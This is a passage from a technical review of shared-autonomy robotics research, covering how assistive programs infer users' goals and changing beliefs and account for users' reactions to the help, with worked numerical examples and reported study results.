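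Reddy, Dragan and Levine also tried doing without a user model. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they trained a program by trial and error to predict how well each action would turn out, given the situation and the user's input. It discards the actions that score too low and executes whichever of the rest is closest to what the user asked for. They chose this rule because people rely on seeing the effects of their commands, and those commands become less informative if the program keeps ignoring them. The program can train with a person in the loop, so its experience can include that person's reactions to its help. However, it doesn't produce an explicit estimate of what the user believes that a designer could inspect or correct.

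### Correcting the belief instead of the motion

More recent work uses an estimate of the user's beliefs to teach the user instead of adapting the robot. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents SENSEI, a system that compares a person's actions with an expert's to infer which facts about the task the person has wrong. SENSEI represents knowledge as separate components, such as what an action requires and what it changes. One neural network picks out the components the person seems to misunderstand, and another predicts what they believe instead. The system then gives the person a short written tip.

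SENSEI trained only on simulated users with one misconception each, but it could also identify two or three at once. This matters because misconceptions interact. For example, a cook who confuses salt with sugar and doesn't know how to open the cupboard behaves differently from someone with only one of those problems.

Twenty people then tried SENSEI in a soup-making game. Hiranaka and colleagues created false or missing beliefs by withholding instructions, such as how to open a locked door, so they knew which beliefs needed correcting. SENSEI corrected 89.5 per cent of them. However, only 55.5 per cent of its corrections were both needed and successful, and participants reported 1.90 helpful and 1.64 unhelpful tips per session. After the tips, the overlap between their actions and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone received tips before the second attempt,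 so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The equivalent for the user with the wrong gain would be to tell them that the arm moves 0.5 centimetres per unit. They would then command 8, which would still be correct with the help switched off. A wrong diagnosis also does less harm this way, since the user can ignore a tip they don't need, whereas the transfer method would make the arm overshoot.

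But SENSEI deals with facts that a person can read and apply, in a task whose goal it is given. Joystick control depends partly on beliefs that people can't easily state or change on request. Telling a Lunar Lander player that they underestimate gravity might not make them fire the engine at the right moment.

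## Tracking a user whose beliefs about the robot change

Most players learn when to fire the engine by flying the craft, so their beliefs change while the program is trying to infer them. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treat the user's beliefs as a state that changes over time, like the position of the robot's arm, and try to learn the rule that governs those changes. Help affects how the beliefs change because it alters what the user sees the robot do.

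### A rule for how beliefs change

Let θ_H stand for what the user currently believes about something they are still learning, such as how strongly the arm responds or whether it drifts to one side. After each command the user sees where the arm went and revises that belief:

θ_H(t+1) = f_L( θ_H(0), x(0), …, x(t+1), u_H(0), …, u_H(t) )

Here θ_H(0) is the initial belief, x(t) is the situation at step t and u_H(t) is the user's command. The learning rule f_L can depend on the whole history. Tian and colleagues learn f_L from recordings of people using a robot for the first time. They don't assume that people follow Bayes' rule, since people may overlook small surprises or misjudge things in a consistent direction.

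Commands follow the noisily rational model, with values that depend on the current belief:

p(u_H | x; θ_H) = exp(Q_H(x, u_H; θ_H)) / ∫ exp(Q_H(x, u; θ_H)) du

The integral replaces the usual sum because commands are continuous. The model assumes the user plans with their current belief and doesn't account for learning more later, so it leaves out pushes that someone makes only to find out how the arm responds.

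The program then looks for the initial belief and the approximate learning rule f_φ, with adjustable parameters φ, that maximise

Σ_demonstrations Σ_t log p(u_H(t) | x(t); θ_H(t))

where each θ_H(t) has to follow from f_φ. In the previous section's example, a user who believed the gain was 1 commanded 4 units to move the arm 4 centimetres. If the same user later commands 5 units for that distance, and then 8, their believed gain has fallen to 0.8 and then to the true value of 0.5. The program has to find a rule that produces this sequence from what the user saw. It has to infer the beliefs and the rule together, from the same commands.

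### Making the problem solvable

In general, this problem is intractable. The values Q_H change whenever the user's belief changes, so the program would have to solve a new planning problem at every step of every recording, for each candidate rule. To improve the rule gradually, it would also need to calculate how Q_H changes when the belief changes slightly.

Tian and colleagues avoid this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They assume that the user expects the arm to move linearly, x' = A·x + B·u_H, and dislikes distance from the goal and effort in proportion to their squares. With x measured from the goal, the reward is

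r_H(x, u_H) = −xᵀQx − u_HᵀRu_H

where the matrices Q and R set how much distance and effort matter. Control theory has an exact solution for this case:

Q_H(x, u_H; θ_H) = r_H(x, u_H) − x'ᵀPx'

The matrix P comes from the standard Riccati equation and depends on the user's beliefs. The best command is then a fixed multiple of the distance to the goal, and the noisily rational user's commands form a bell curve around that command.

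For a hand that moves along a line, with equal weight on distance and effort, that multiple is 0.62 if the user believes the gain is 1 and 0.78 if they believe it is 0.5. From 10 centimetres away, the first belief leads to a command of about 6.2 units and the second to about 7.8. The program can use a formula to calculate the command from the belief, and can also calculate how a small change in the belief would change the command.

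The learning rule is a transformer, a neural network designed for sequences. At each step it takes in the situation, the command and the resulting situation, and outputs the next θ_H. Every stage has a derivative, so gradient methods can train the network. But the method can represent only beliefs that fit the linear-quadratic form, and the network needs a lot of data. If people have another consistent bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network may wrongly represent it as a change in belief.

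### Teaching simulated users

Tian and colleagues simulated the users so that they could compare the inferred beliefs with the true ones. In one task, the user kept a falling lander upright. In another, the user steered an arm through a series of known goals, but a faulty motor made it lag in one direction. The lander or arm executed an equal blend of the user's command and the program's. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each environment, with random robot actions so that the data covered many ways beliefs might change.

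The gradient learner, a simulated user, adjusted its belief slightly after every step. The threshold learner, another simulated user, did the same but ignored small discrepancies. For both, the program's error in estimating θ_H fell as its predictions of commands improved, although it had no access to the users' beliefs.

The program then used the learned rule to teach. Its reward was

−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

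where θ* describes the real dynamics and u is the blended command. The program therefore gains by correcting the user's belief and loses by changing their command. Active teaching corrected beliefs significantly faster than letting users learn alone or perturbing their commands at random, and did about as well as a planner that had the true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once the belief was accurate. The exception was the threshold learner on the arm, whose remaining errors were too small to trigger any learning, so the program kept pushing.

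The way these users learn favours teaching, however. Both adjust θ_H to make the command that the robot just executed more probable under their own model. When they practise alone, that command is their own, which their current belief already explains, so they learn little from it. With teaching, the executed command includes the program's correction. A person mostly learns from how the arm moves, and so could make more progress alone than these users do.

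A third simulated user, the Bayesian learner, assigns a probability to each possible belief and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It appears only in separate simulations, in which the robot's help changes what the user wants.

### Teaching people to steer a biased arm

In the user study, Tian and colleagues fitted the learning rule to 12 people and tested the teaching program on another ten. Participants pointed a finger at a webcam to steer a seven-jointed robot arm through four goals arranged in a diamond. Software gave the arm a hidden bias along one of two directions. Each person practised with one bias without teaching and with the other under active teaching, in varying order. They made three attempts of about a minute each in both conditions.

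Participants' commands were closer to optimal with teaching (main effect, F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). At the start, the program exaggerated the bias, sending the arm further off course than it would have gone on its own. Participants then steered closer to the intended path than they did at the same stage without teaching. However, their ratings showed no significant difference in how well they thought they performed (p = 0.689) or understood the robot (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference.

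The study measured the squared distance between each command and the best command for the real dynamics, not people's beliefs. That distance shrinks if someone comes to understand the bias, but also if they get into the habit of pushing slightly to one side. The program also kept contributing its half of the blend throughout the teaching condition, so we can't tell from the experiment how well people would have steered the biased arm once the teaching stopped.

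The model's training data came from 12 people who all steered without assistance. It therefore included no examples of people learning while a program also pushed the arm, a situation that random robot actions had covered in the simulations. The teaching still worked, which suggests that the learning rule generalized well enough for this simple bias and a few minutes of practice.

### Mistaking the help for the machine

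Like Javdani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues assume that the user plans as if the robot exerted no control. The learning rule also omits the program's action. Help affects learning only through the situations it produces, so when the arm moves further than expected, the modelled user attributes the extra movement to the arm itself. Tian and colleagues say the model suits people who work alone or are unaware of how the robot is guiding them.

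Suppose an arm moves 1 centimetre per unit of input, and the user wants each command to bring the hand 2 centimetres closer to cup B, on the right. The help adds 1 centimetre to the right each time. The user takes this for a fault in the arm and estimates its drift, w. After every command they correct the estimate by half of the surprise:

w_new = w_old + ½ · (distance moved − distance expected)

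| Moment | Drift the user believes in | Command | Arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First command with help | 0 | 2 | 3 cm |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 cm |
| Third | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 cm |
| After many more | 1 | 1 | 2 cm |
| Help switched off, first command | 1 | 1 | 1 cm |
| Help switched off, second command | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 cm |

With the help on, the user eventually steers perfectly. When the help stops, the arm covers only half the intended distance because the user is still compensating for a drift that is no longer there. The error fades as they relearn how the arm moves.

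People do something similar when a force acts on their own limbs. *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements* describes how, after long exposure to a predictable force, a person's internal model fits the arm and the force together, so the person makes a faulty movement when the force is unexpectedly removed. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, ten people walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed their legs upward. They gradually brought their steps back towards normal. When the push stopped, they showed after-effects, which disappeared with further steps. The after-effects in these studies don't show what people consciously thought was causing the force.

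A program that tracks the user's belief about the drift can read their settled command of 1 as "move 2 centimetres", but one that uses the real dynamics will misread it, as with the mistaken gain. The tracking program also has to keep using the old belief after the help stops, because the user's belief doesn't change immediately.

A second user knows that the pull comes from the assistance. They also expect an extra centimetre and give the same command of 1, so the two users' commands are identical as long as the help stays constant. If both see the help turn off, the second user immediately commands 2, while the first keeps commanding 1 until the arm falls short. If the program instead switches to cup A and pulls 1 centimetre to the left, the first user's command of 1 leaves the arm where it is. The second user will command 3 if they can tell that the program has switched.

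The model that Tian and colleagues used for the arm can represent the first user, because θ_H includes a constant bias, but not the second, whose expectations depend on what the program is doing. *A Bayesian Model of Sensory Adaptation* describes a possible starting point, a model by Berniker and Kording that estimates internal and external causes of movement errors separately. An assistance program could likewise keep separate estimates of the user's beliefs about the arm and about the help, but it would have to vary the help to tell them apart.

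Users may also credit themselves with what the help did. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, warn that a learner can take a good result as a sign that their wrong input was right. For example, if a driver brakes too late but the program slows the car in time, the driver may conclude that late braking works.

They consider the linear-quadratic model of learning a strong assumption and avoid modelling how people learn. Their program compares how well novices do from each situation with and without help. It then guides the learner towards situations where help makes the most difference, because these are hard for the learner but within reach. The simulated version of the method also reduces its help in those situations.

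Unlike the teaching study, their experiments measured what people could do after the help ended. In a driving simulator, 30 students drove a racing circuit alone, practised in one of three ways, and then drove alone again. Lap times improved about five times as much after the new method as after ordinary blending in which the program had a weight of 0.8. Practice without help improved lap times even more, but the new method led to fewer than half as many collisions. The smaller improvement after blending fits the worry about misplaced credit, although people may also learn less from blending because they do less of the driving.

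### Beliefs that build up over many encounters

People form some beliefs about a robot only after meeting it many times. *AToM* (2025) models people who learn that a robot will avoid collisions and so start passing closer to it, and it updates its model of their beliefs as this happens. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) separates a person's immediate reaction to the robot from slower changes in how they respond, and lets the robot's actions influence both.

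*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-speed structure to drivers who repeatedly meet a robot car merging into their lane. The slow variable is the driver's belief φ, from 0 (the car will assert itself) to 1 (the car will give way). The fast variable is z, the driver's current strategy for balancing progress against safety. A particle filter keeps many guesses about φ, each with its own set of guesses about z, and gives more weight to those that fit what happens.

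The driver's actions depend on φ only through z, so the actions alone don't identify the belief. The filter therefore also uses the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. If the robot merges aggressively, the filter infers that the driver now expects the robot not to yield. This evidence comes largely from the robot's conduct and provides little information about how the driver interpreted it.

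Thirty people drove 20 encounters with each of three versions of the controller. The filter's errors were small, but Mun and colleagues had no access to the drivers' real beliefs, so they measured the errors against beliefs they reconstructed afterwards, using much the same model and the same evidence from the gap. The live estimate and the reconstruction could therefore both be wrong in the same way. The questionnaire provides an independent but coarse check. Participants found the version designed to be predictable easier to anticipate than the one that switched strategy (median ratings of 6 and 4 out of 7).

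### What a program can learn from someone still learning

According to recent theory, whether an observer can recover the preferences of someone whose choices are still improving depends heavily on how that person learns.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the learner improves by gradient steps of a known, small size. A change in behaviour then carries information about the reward, because an action becomes more likely after it has paid off. The observer can't see the learner's policy, so it groups B successive attempts and estimates one policy for the group. With high probability, the average squared error for the first policy in the group is at most

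4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (B·T) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

Here ε limits how much the policy changes between attempts, T is the number of recorded actions per attempt, γ is the discount factor, |Π| is the number of possible policies and δ sets the confidence level. Larger groups provide more data, which shrinks the middle term, but they mix behaviour from different stages of learning, which increases the other two.

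With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, T = 100 and ln(|Π|/δ) = 10, the bound for a single attempt is 0.2. It falls to 0.07 with groups of ten attempts but rises to 0.22 with groups of 60, slightly worse than for a single attempt. The guarantee covers the estimated policy but not the reward that the program derives from it. A person's learning rate is also unknown in practice.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker assumptions about how the user learns. It first considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero over time. If the learner's total loss after T rounds is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a program that always predicts the learner's previous choice loses at most 1 + f(T).

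For such a learner, no method can guarantee much more than finding the best action. Someone who always takes cup B might care only about B or might like both cups equally, and any estimate of their preferences will be wrong in at least one of these cases. Finding the best action is enough for a robot that only has to fetch the favourite, but not for one that has to judge whether A would do when B is out of reach.

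Noisily rational learners reveal more because they sometimes choose the second-best option. If their estimates approach the true values fast enough, the program can infer those values from how often they choose each option. With β = 1, someone who takes B 70 per cent of the time values it about 0.85 more than A, since log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. If their first 20 choices were random and the rest split exactly 70–30, the program would estimate this difference as 0.66 after 100 choices and 0.83 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the program's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error tends to zero. The program needs the value of β, and the bound weakens when the user rarely chooses some options.

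This guarantee requires the learner's beliefs to approach the truth, which help can prevent. A user who blames the arm for the help's pull comes to believe that the arm drifts by 1 centimetre, which is true of the arm and help together but not of the arm alone. If a program interprets the commands using a model of the arm alone, the error never shrinks and the guarantee does not apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program only observes, and they leave open what it could gain by acting.

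*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier model that does include help. A person repeatedly asks for one of several options whose rewards they don't yet know. The robot decides which option they get, and only the person sees the reward. If the person asks most often for the option with the best rewards so far, there is a robot strategy that will eventually settle on the best option, provided it makes sure the person keeps trying them all.

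The robot can settle on a worse option if it follows the obvious strategy of choosing whatever the person has requested most often. Suppose a good but unfamiliar option disappoints on its first trial. The person returns to the familiar one, the robot counts this as a preference, and neither tries the better option again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when the person always requests what has looked best so far. The robot's estimate is again self-confirming, because its choices keep the person from having the experience that would have changed their mind.

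They also simulated games of 50 rounds with four options. For a learner who usually requested the best option so far and occasionally a random one, help based on the correct learning model raised the score by 2.13 points, while help that assumed the person already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. That assumption made help worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner tested. The robot trained on this first learner also helped the three other kinds that had room to improve, so an imperfect model of learning was often better than none.

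## Models that expect the user to react

A program can track what users believe about the arm and still leave its own help out of the likelihood. An assistance-aware user model puts it in. If a is the help, the update becomes

b_new(g) ∝ p(u | x, a, g) · b_old(g)

The program always knows a, because it chose it. The hard part is knowing how people's commands change with a.

### One command, two readings

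Suppose the arm's heading is the sum of the user's command, u, and the help, a. Goal A lies at heading 0 and goal B at heading 1. The user can give any whole-number command from −2 to 2, and the help is pulling by −1. A user who wants A and has felt the pull commands 1 to cancel it, so the arm moves toward A at heading 0.

An assistance-independent program scores that command with p(u | g) ∝ exp(−(u − g)²). By this measure a command of 1 fits B perfectly and misses A by 1, so it favours B by about 2.7 to 1. An assistance-aware program uses

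p(u | a, g) ∝ exp(−(u + a − g)²)

and scores the heading that results from the command and the help together. That heading is 0, so the same command favours A by about 2.1 to 1. (The ratio is below 2.7 because a user who wants B would need a command of 2, the joystick's limit. They can't overshoot it, so the model gives the commands just below it more probability.)

If both programs start from even odds, after four such commands the first assigns B a probability of about 0.98 and the second assigns A about 0.96.

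The aware program isn't always the one that gets it right. The table shows how each program reads a single command from four users.

| User | Command | Assistance-independent program favours | Assistance-aware program favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, ignores the pull | 0 | A, 2.7 to 1 | A, 15.9 to 1 |
| Wants A, cancels the pull | 1 | B, 2.7 to 1 (wrong) | A, 2.1 to 1 |
| Wants B, ignores the pull | 1 | B, 2.7 to 1 | A, 2.1 to 1 (wrong) |
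| Wants B, cancels the pull | 2 | B, 20.3 to 1 | B, 3.4 to 1 |

The two users in the middle give the same command for different reasons. But the one who wants B would see the arm heading for A and would probably push harder after a moment. Someone who keeps commanding 1 is more likely to be happy with where the arm is going. So the aware reading is safer for a sustained push than for the first push after the help changes.

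A program could also allow for both users who react to the help and users who ignore it. If it gives them equal probability, the probability that the user wants B is 0.51 after four commands of 1. The program is no longer confidently wrong, but it has learned almost nothing about the user's goal. It has to change the help to tell the two users apart. When the pull stops, the command from the user who wants A drops to 0, while the command from the user who wants B and ignores the help stays at 1.

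The top row of the table also covers a joystick at rest. The aware model treats this as strong evidence for A, since someone who wanted B would almost certainly oppose a pull of −1. That is reasonable if the user is watching and free to push. But if they are pressing the mode button or looking away, two updates still raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.996, solely because of the program's own pull. An assistance-aware model can therefore also produce a self-confirming estimate, and does so faster than the simpler model.

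### Learning reactions from assisted use

One way to get such a model is to learn it from people using the robot with the help on. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, a workshop proposal from 2016, start from a model of how people steer without help and change it as little as possible. Among all the models that reproduce chosen averages in the assisted data, they pick the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unassisted model. The solution has the form

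p(u | h) ∝ p_direct(u | h) · exp(w · f(u, h))

where h is a short history of positions, commands and help, f is a set of features of the command, and w holds their weights. Suppose the only feature is whether the user pushes against the direction of the help. If people push that way 10 per cent of the time without help and 25 per cent with it, w is log 3, which triples the odds of such a push. The rest of the unassisted model stays as it was.

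The program would then simulate the user's reactions a few steps ahead and avoid help that people tend to resist. This is much slower than the method in Javdani's published systems, which assumed that the user was about to let go. The proposal describes a planned test on a grid but reports no results.

Each trial in the training data also needs a goal label. If the program takes whatever object the arm reached as the goal, some labels will be wrong. For example, it would record participants in the gaze study who gave up and accepted the robot's cup as having wanted that cup all along.

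In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a user model predicted people's actions in assisted sessions better when it was trained on assisted play. The researchers recorded five people building houses in a Minecraft-like game over 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with help from an experienced player. They then trained neural networks to predict each person's next action. On the assisted sessions, cross-entropy (lower is better) was 2.15 for the network trained on solo play, 2.06 for the one trained on assisted play and 1.99 for the one trained on both. The network trained on assisted play gave the actions people took about 9 per cent more probability on average than the one trained on solo play. Adding the solo sessions gained another 7 per cent, so with this few people the amount of data mattered about as much as where it came from.

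The gap could well be larger for a robot arm, because the help affects every movement a joystick user makes, whereas a builder can work on one wall while the assistant works on another.

### Inferring how ready someone is to switch

A designer can assume a form for users' reactions and infer a parameter, instead of learning the reactions from scratch. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) does this for users who may give up their own goal and adopt the robot's. When the robot seems to be heading for a different goal, the user switches to it with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Users can't see the robot's goal, so the model assumes they infer it from the robot's last few movements (only the last one in the experiment).

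The program estimates α and the goal together:

b_new(α, g′) ∝ p(u | x, g′) · Σ_g P(g′ | g, α, a) · b_old(α, g)

Suppose the program initially gives a probability of 1 to the user wanting the left of two bottles, and 0.5 each to an adaptability α of 0.25 and 0.75. The robot then moves clearly to the right. If people push towards their current goal 90 per cent of the time, the probability of a push to the right is 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7 when α is 0.75, and 0.3 when α is 0.25. After a push to the right, the program gives a probability of 0.7 to the higher α and 0.9 to the user now wanting the right-hand bottle. After a push to the left, it gives 0.7 to the lower α and 0.9 to the user still wanting the left-hand bottle.

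Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the robot knows which goal is better, for instance because one bottle is too heavy to lift safely. In their experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of apparent disagreement with the user reduced the reward by 0.32. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the extra point offsets about three steps of disagreement. The robot will keep moving toward the better bottle if it expects the user to switch, but will go along with the user's choice if it has found the user stubborn.

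Fifty-one people each used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table three times. After the participants chose which bottle to take first, the researchers made the other one the better choice. The robot always went for the better bottle in one group, followed the participant's preference in another, and inferred how adaptable the participant was in the third.

In the third group, whose robot inferred how adaptable they were, 9 of 16 people guided the robot to the better bottle in the final trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. When the robot followed people's preferences, 15 of 17 stuck to their first choice throughout. The researchers had warned both groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, so the warning alone doesn't explain why more people switched in the third group. That group rated their trust in the robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than people whose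 robot ignored their preferences (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from people whose robot followed them.

The experiment is good evidence that help can change what people are trying to do, which a program that assumes each user has a fixed goal can't represent. But the participants had little reason to care which bottle went first, so the experiment probably overstates how readily people would switch between, say, two foods. It also didn't check whether the inferred α predicted what each person did next. In simulation, even users with α = 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's goal, because they started by moving straight ahead and the robot was already close to its own goal by the time it recognised them as stubborn.

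This model would not solve the compensation problem. The help affects the chance that the user switches goals, but not the likelihood of a command, p(u | x, g′). In the heading example, the program would mistake a user who cancels the pull on the way to A for someone who wants B and refuses to adapt.

### When new help makes old data stale

Once a program has a model of how users react to its help, it will use the model to choose better help. Users then react to the new help, so the data used to build the model no longer match how they use the robot.

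Including a in the likelihood avoids part of this problem. If people respond to a given pull in a stable way, old sessions remain good evidence of that response, whichever program produced the pull. They stop being good evidence when the new help differs from anything in the recordings, or when users' expectations have changed, as can happen in models that track users' beliefs.

The simplest response is to keep refitting the model. In the workshop proposal, Javdani and colleagues propose collecting data with the current help, adding them to all the earlier data, refitting and repeating. The drawback is that people have to use each unfinished version over a series of sessions.

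Refitting may not settle down either, though it does in this example. A program is designed to deliver a net pull of 1, so it adds the resistance it predicts, c, and pulls by 1 + c. The user pushes back with half the strength of the pull. The program starts at c = 0 and refits to the latest session each time. Its estimates of c are 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and they approach 1. At c = 1, the program pulls by 2, the user pushes back by 1, and the prediction is exactly right.

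Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the theory of models that change the data they learn from. A stable point is a model that fits best on the data it causes, and repeated refitting leads to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data moves the slope of the error. After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. In the example, γ equals β and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. If the user pushed back with 1.2 times the pull, the expected resistance would go from 1.2 to 2.6 to 4.4 and keep growing until the joystick or the motors reached their limit.

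A stable point can still be a bad outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. In the example, the user and the program push against each other indefinitely while the model predicts perfectly. The earlier sessions contained evidence that the user resists less when the program pulls less, but the program has discarded them. This is a reason to keep old data, even if it makes refitting slower.

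*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) provides some evidence that people and machines settle into an equilibrium when each adapts to the other. In one experiment, 20 people moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their input and on a hidden action by the machine. After every pair of trials, the machine estimated how the person was responding to it, then chose its best policy given that estimate. Both policies moved towards the equilibrium that game theory predicted.

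In another of their experiments, the machine adjusted its policy to lower its own cost. It ended up near its own optimum and left the 20 players worse off, although each of them responded sensibly to what they saw. So two machines can both reach a stable outcome with their users but leave those users in very different positions. The games were very simple, with a single number as the input and each person's goal fixed by the researchers.

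A program can also compute the point where both sides would settle, instead of waiting to reach it. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) does this for a motorised wrist exoskeleton that helps its wearer follow a moving target. In its model, the wearer's cost weighs tracking error against effort, and the robot's cost also includes the wearer's effort. From these costs, the controller computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. It keeps searching for the wearer's cost weights that would make this equilibrium match their recent torque and movement, so its explanation of each push already accounts for the robot's help.

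In a test with ten people, the estimated weight on accuracy rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were working and dropped quickly when they relaxed. But in a later experiment with 20 people, the estimate also fell when the researchers increased the robot's help. That shouldn't have happened if the controller had fully separated people's priorities from their reaction to the help. People may care less about accuracy when the robot does more, or the model may miss part of how they react. Its predictions were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because they were too low. The controller also knew the target's path in advance, so it inferred how hard someone was trying, not where they wanted to go.

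### How far to reason about the user's reasoning

The circularity can also continue inside a single user model. The user reacts to the program, the program adjusts for that reaction, the user adjusts for the program's adjustment, and so on. Most designers would want to stop after a step or two, but they would have to decide exactly where.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two stopping points. A literal user, H₀, simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic user, H₁, also acts so as to inform a program that takes them literally. The programs R₀ and R₁ respond as well as possible to H₀ and H₁. If U is the payoff that user and program share, then

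U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof uses three facts: R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. A robot that treats a literal user as pedagogic therefore does no better, and often does worse, than one that treats a pedagogic user as literal.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests these four pairings in a simulated cooking game. With noisily rational users, the pairs made the right recipe 97, 75, 48 and 41 per cent of the time, in the same order as the inequality. The literal program has the better worst case, 48 per cent against 41. But the pedagogic program does 22 percentage points better with a pedagogic user and only about 7 worse with a literal one, so it does better on average once roughly a quarter of users are pedagogic.

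The pedagogic program did less well with real people. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid, some of whom knew that a learner would study their route. The literal program inferred the rules of the grid at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, even from the people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of those people better than the literal model did. Simulating that mix of people cut the pedagogic program's accuracy to 90 per cent, which explains only part of the gap.

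The proof holds only if the user's adaptation improves the shared result when the program is literal, so it doesn't show that an assistive robot should stay with the assistance-independent model. Someone who cancels a pull on the way to A steers the arm well but makes the program's estimate worse. If the payoff is the accuracy of the estimate, the middle inequality fails, and neither program in the heading example is safer than the other.

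Milli and Dragan also prove that a user model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. In their example, the program assumes that two goals are equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data, and a less accurate user model happens to offset that mistake. The lower cross-entropy in the house-building comparison therefore does not guarantee better goal estimates.

### Showing the user the estimate

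All these models rely on a guess about how users interpret help whose purpose they can't see. The alternative is to show users the robot's estimate of their goal.

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, used a headset that drew the robot's possible paths over the real scene, in brighter orange for likelier goals and fading to nothing for unlikely ones. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance. To decide when, the program calculated how much it expected to lose by acting on its current estimate:

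C(x) = Σ_g b(g) · [ Q_g(x, a_g) − Q_g(x, a) ]

Here a_g is the best action for goal g, and a is the help the program was about to give. C stays small while all the likely goals require much the same motion, and grows when they require different motions, such as when a cup reaches the point between an upper and a lower shelf. The wristband then vibrated at the top and bottom to prompt the user to push up or down.

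Ten people guided the robot through four tasks while playing a distracting game on a screen that faced another way. Compared with showing the estimate on the game's screen, the headset alone didn't significantly reduce the time they spent steering (p = 0.55). Adding the wristband did reduce it significantly, and also raised the robot's final confidence in the right goal relative to steering time. A display evidently helps less if people have to remember to look at it.

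A robot can show the user which target it has inferred through its own movement. In legible shared autonomy, Liu and colleagues score each possible movement by how much more likely a person heading for the inferred object would be to make it than a person heading for the closest rival. In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two neighbouring targets, and the researchers paused each trial halfway so that participants could name the target the robot had inferred. They were correct in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and in 96 to 99 per cent with legible movement. Fifteen people then used a real arm, and legible movement reduced their effort by 27 per cent, although each reach took 12 per cent longer because the arm followed a less direct path.

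Once people can see the estimate, their commands correct what the robot has just shown, so the likelihood should also depend on the displayed estimate b, giving p(u | x, b, g). These corrections are easier to model than reactions to unexplained help because b is known exactly.

Hoegerman and colleagues, whose first two studies found that people give less input when they can see the estimate, propose such a likelihood. It is proportional to exp(−β · cost), with

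cost = (change in distance to g) + b(g) · (size of the command)

The ordinary version has no b(g), so the penalty on effort is always the same. In the new version, the penalty is larger when the display already favours the user's goal. Suppose the display gives A, on the left, a probability of 0.9 and B, on the right, a probability of 0.1. A push of one unit to the right has a total penalty of −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 for a user who wants B, and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for one who wants A. The difference is 2.8, compared with 2 in the ordinary version. A push to the left gives a difference of only 1.2. A push against the display is therefore stronger evidence of the user's goal than a push that agrees with it, which fits the idea that a user who agrees has little reason to push.

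The effect on a wrong estimate is useful but modest. With β = 0.1, if the display shows 0.9 for the wrong object, the user needs nine pushes instead of 11 to bring the other object ahead.

Letting go is the clearest sign of agreement, yet it doesn't change the estimate in this version. Its cost is zero for every goal, and Hoegerman and colleagues don't divide by the total over all commands when they apply the formula. If they did, with β = 1 and three possible commands (push left, push right or do nothing), doing nothing would favour A by about 1.7 to 1. Instead, their program gradually takes more control when the user gives no input. That lets a satisfied user hand over the task without raising the program's confidence in its estimate, which seems sensible when the user may just be distracted.

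Twelve people tried the method in three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a fork and placing it beside a plate. They gave significantly fewer inputs with it than with the display and the ordinary likelihood, or with no display (p < 0.001 in each task), and said that the robot predicted their goals better. However, the new method includes the gradual handover, which would reduce people's input by itself. The study also didn't report how accurate the goal estimates were, so it is better evidence for the method as a whole than for the new likelihood.

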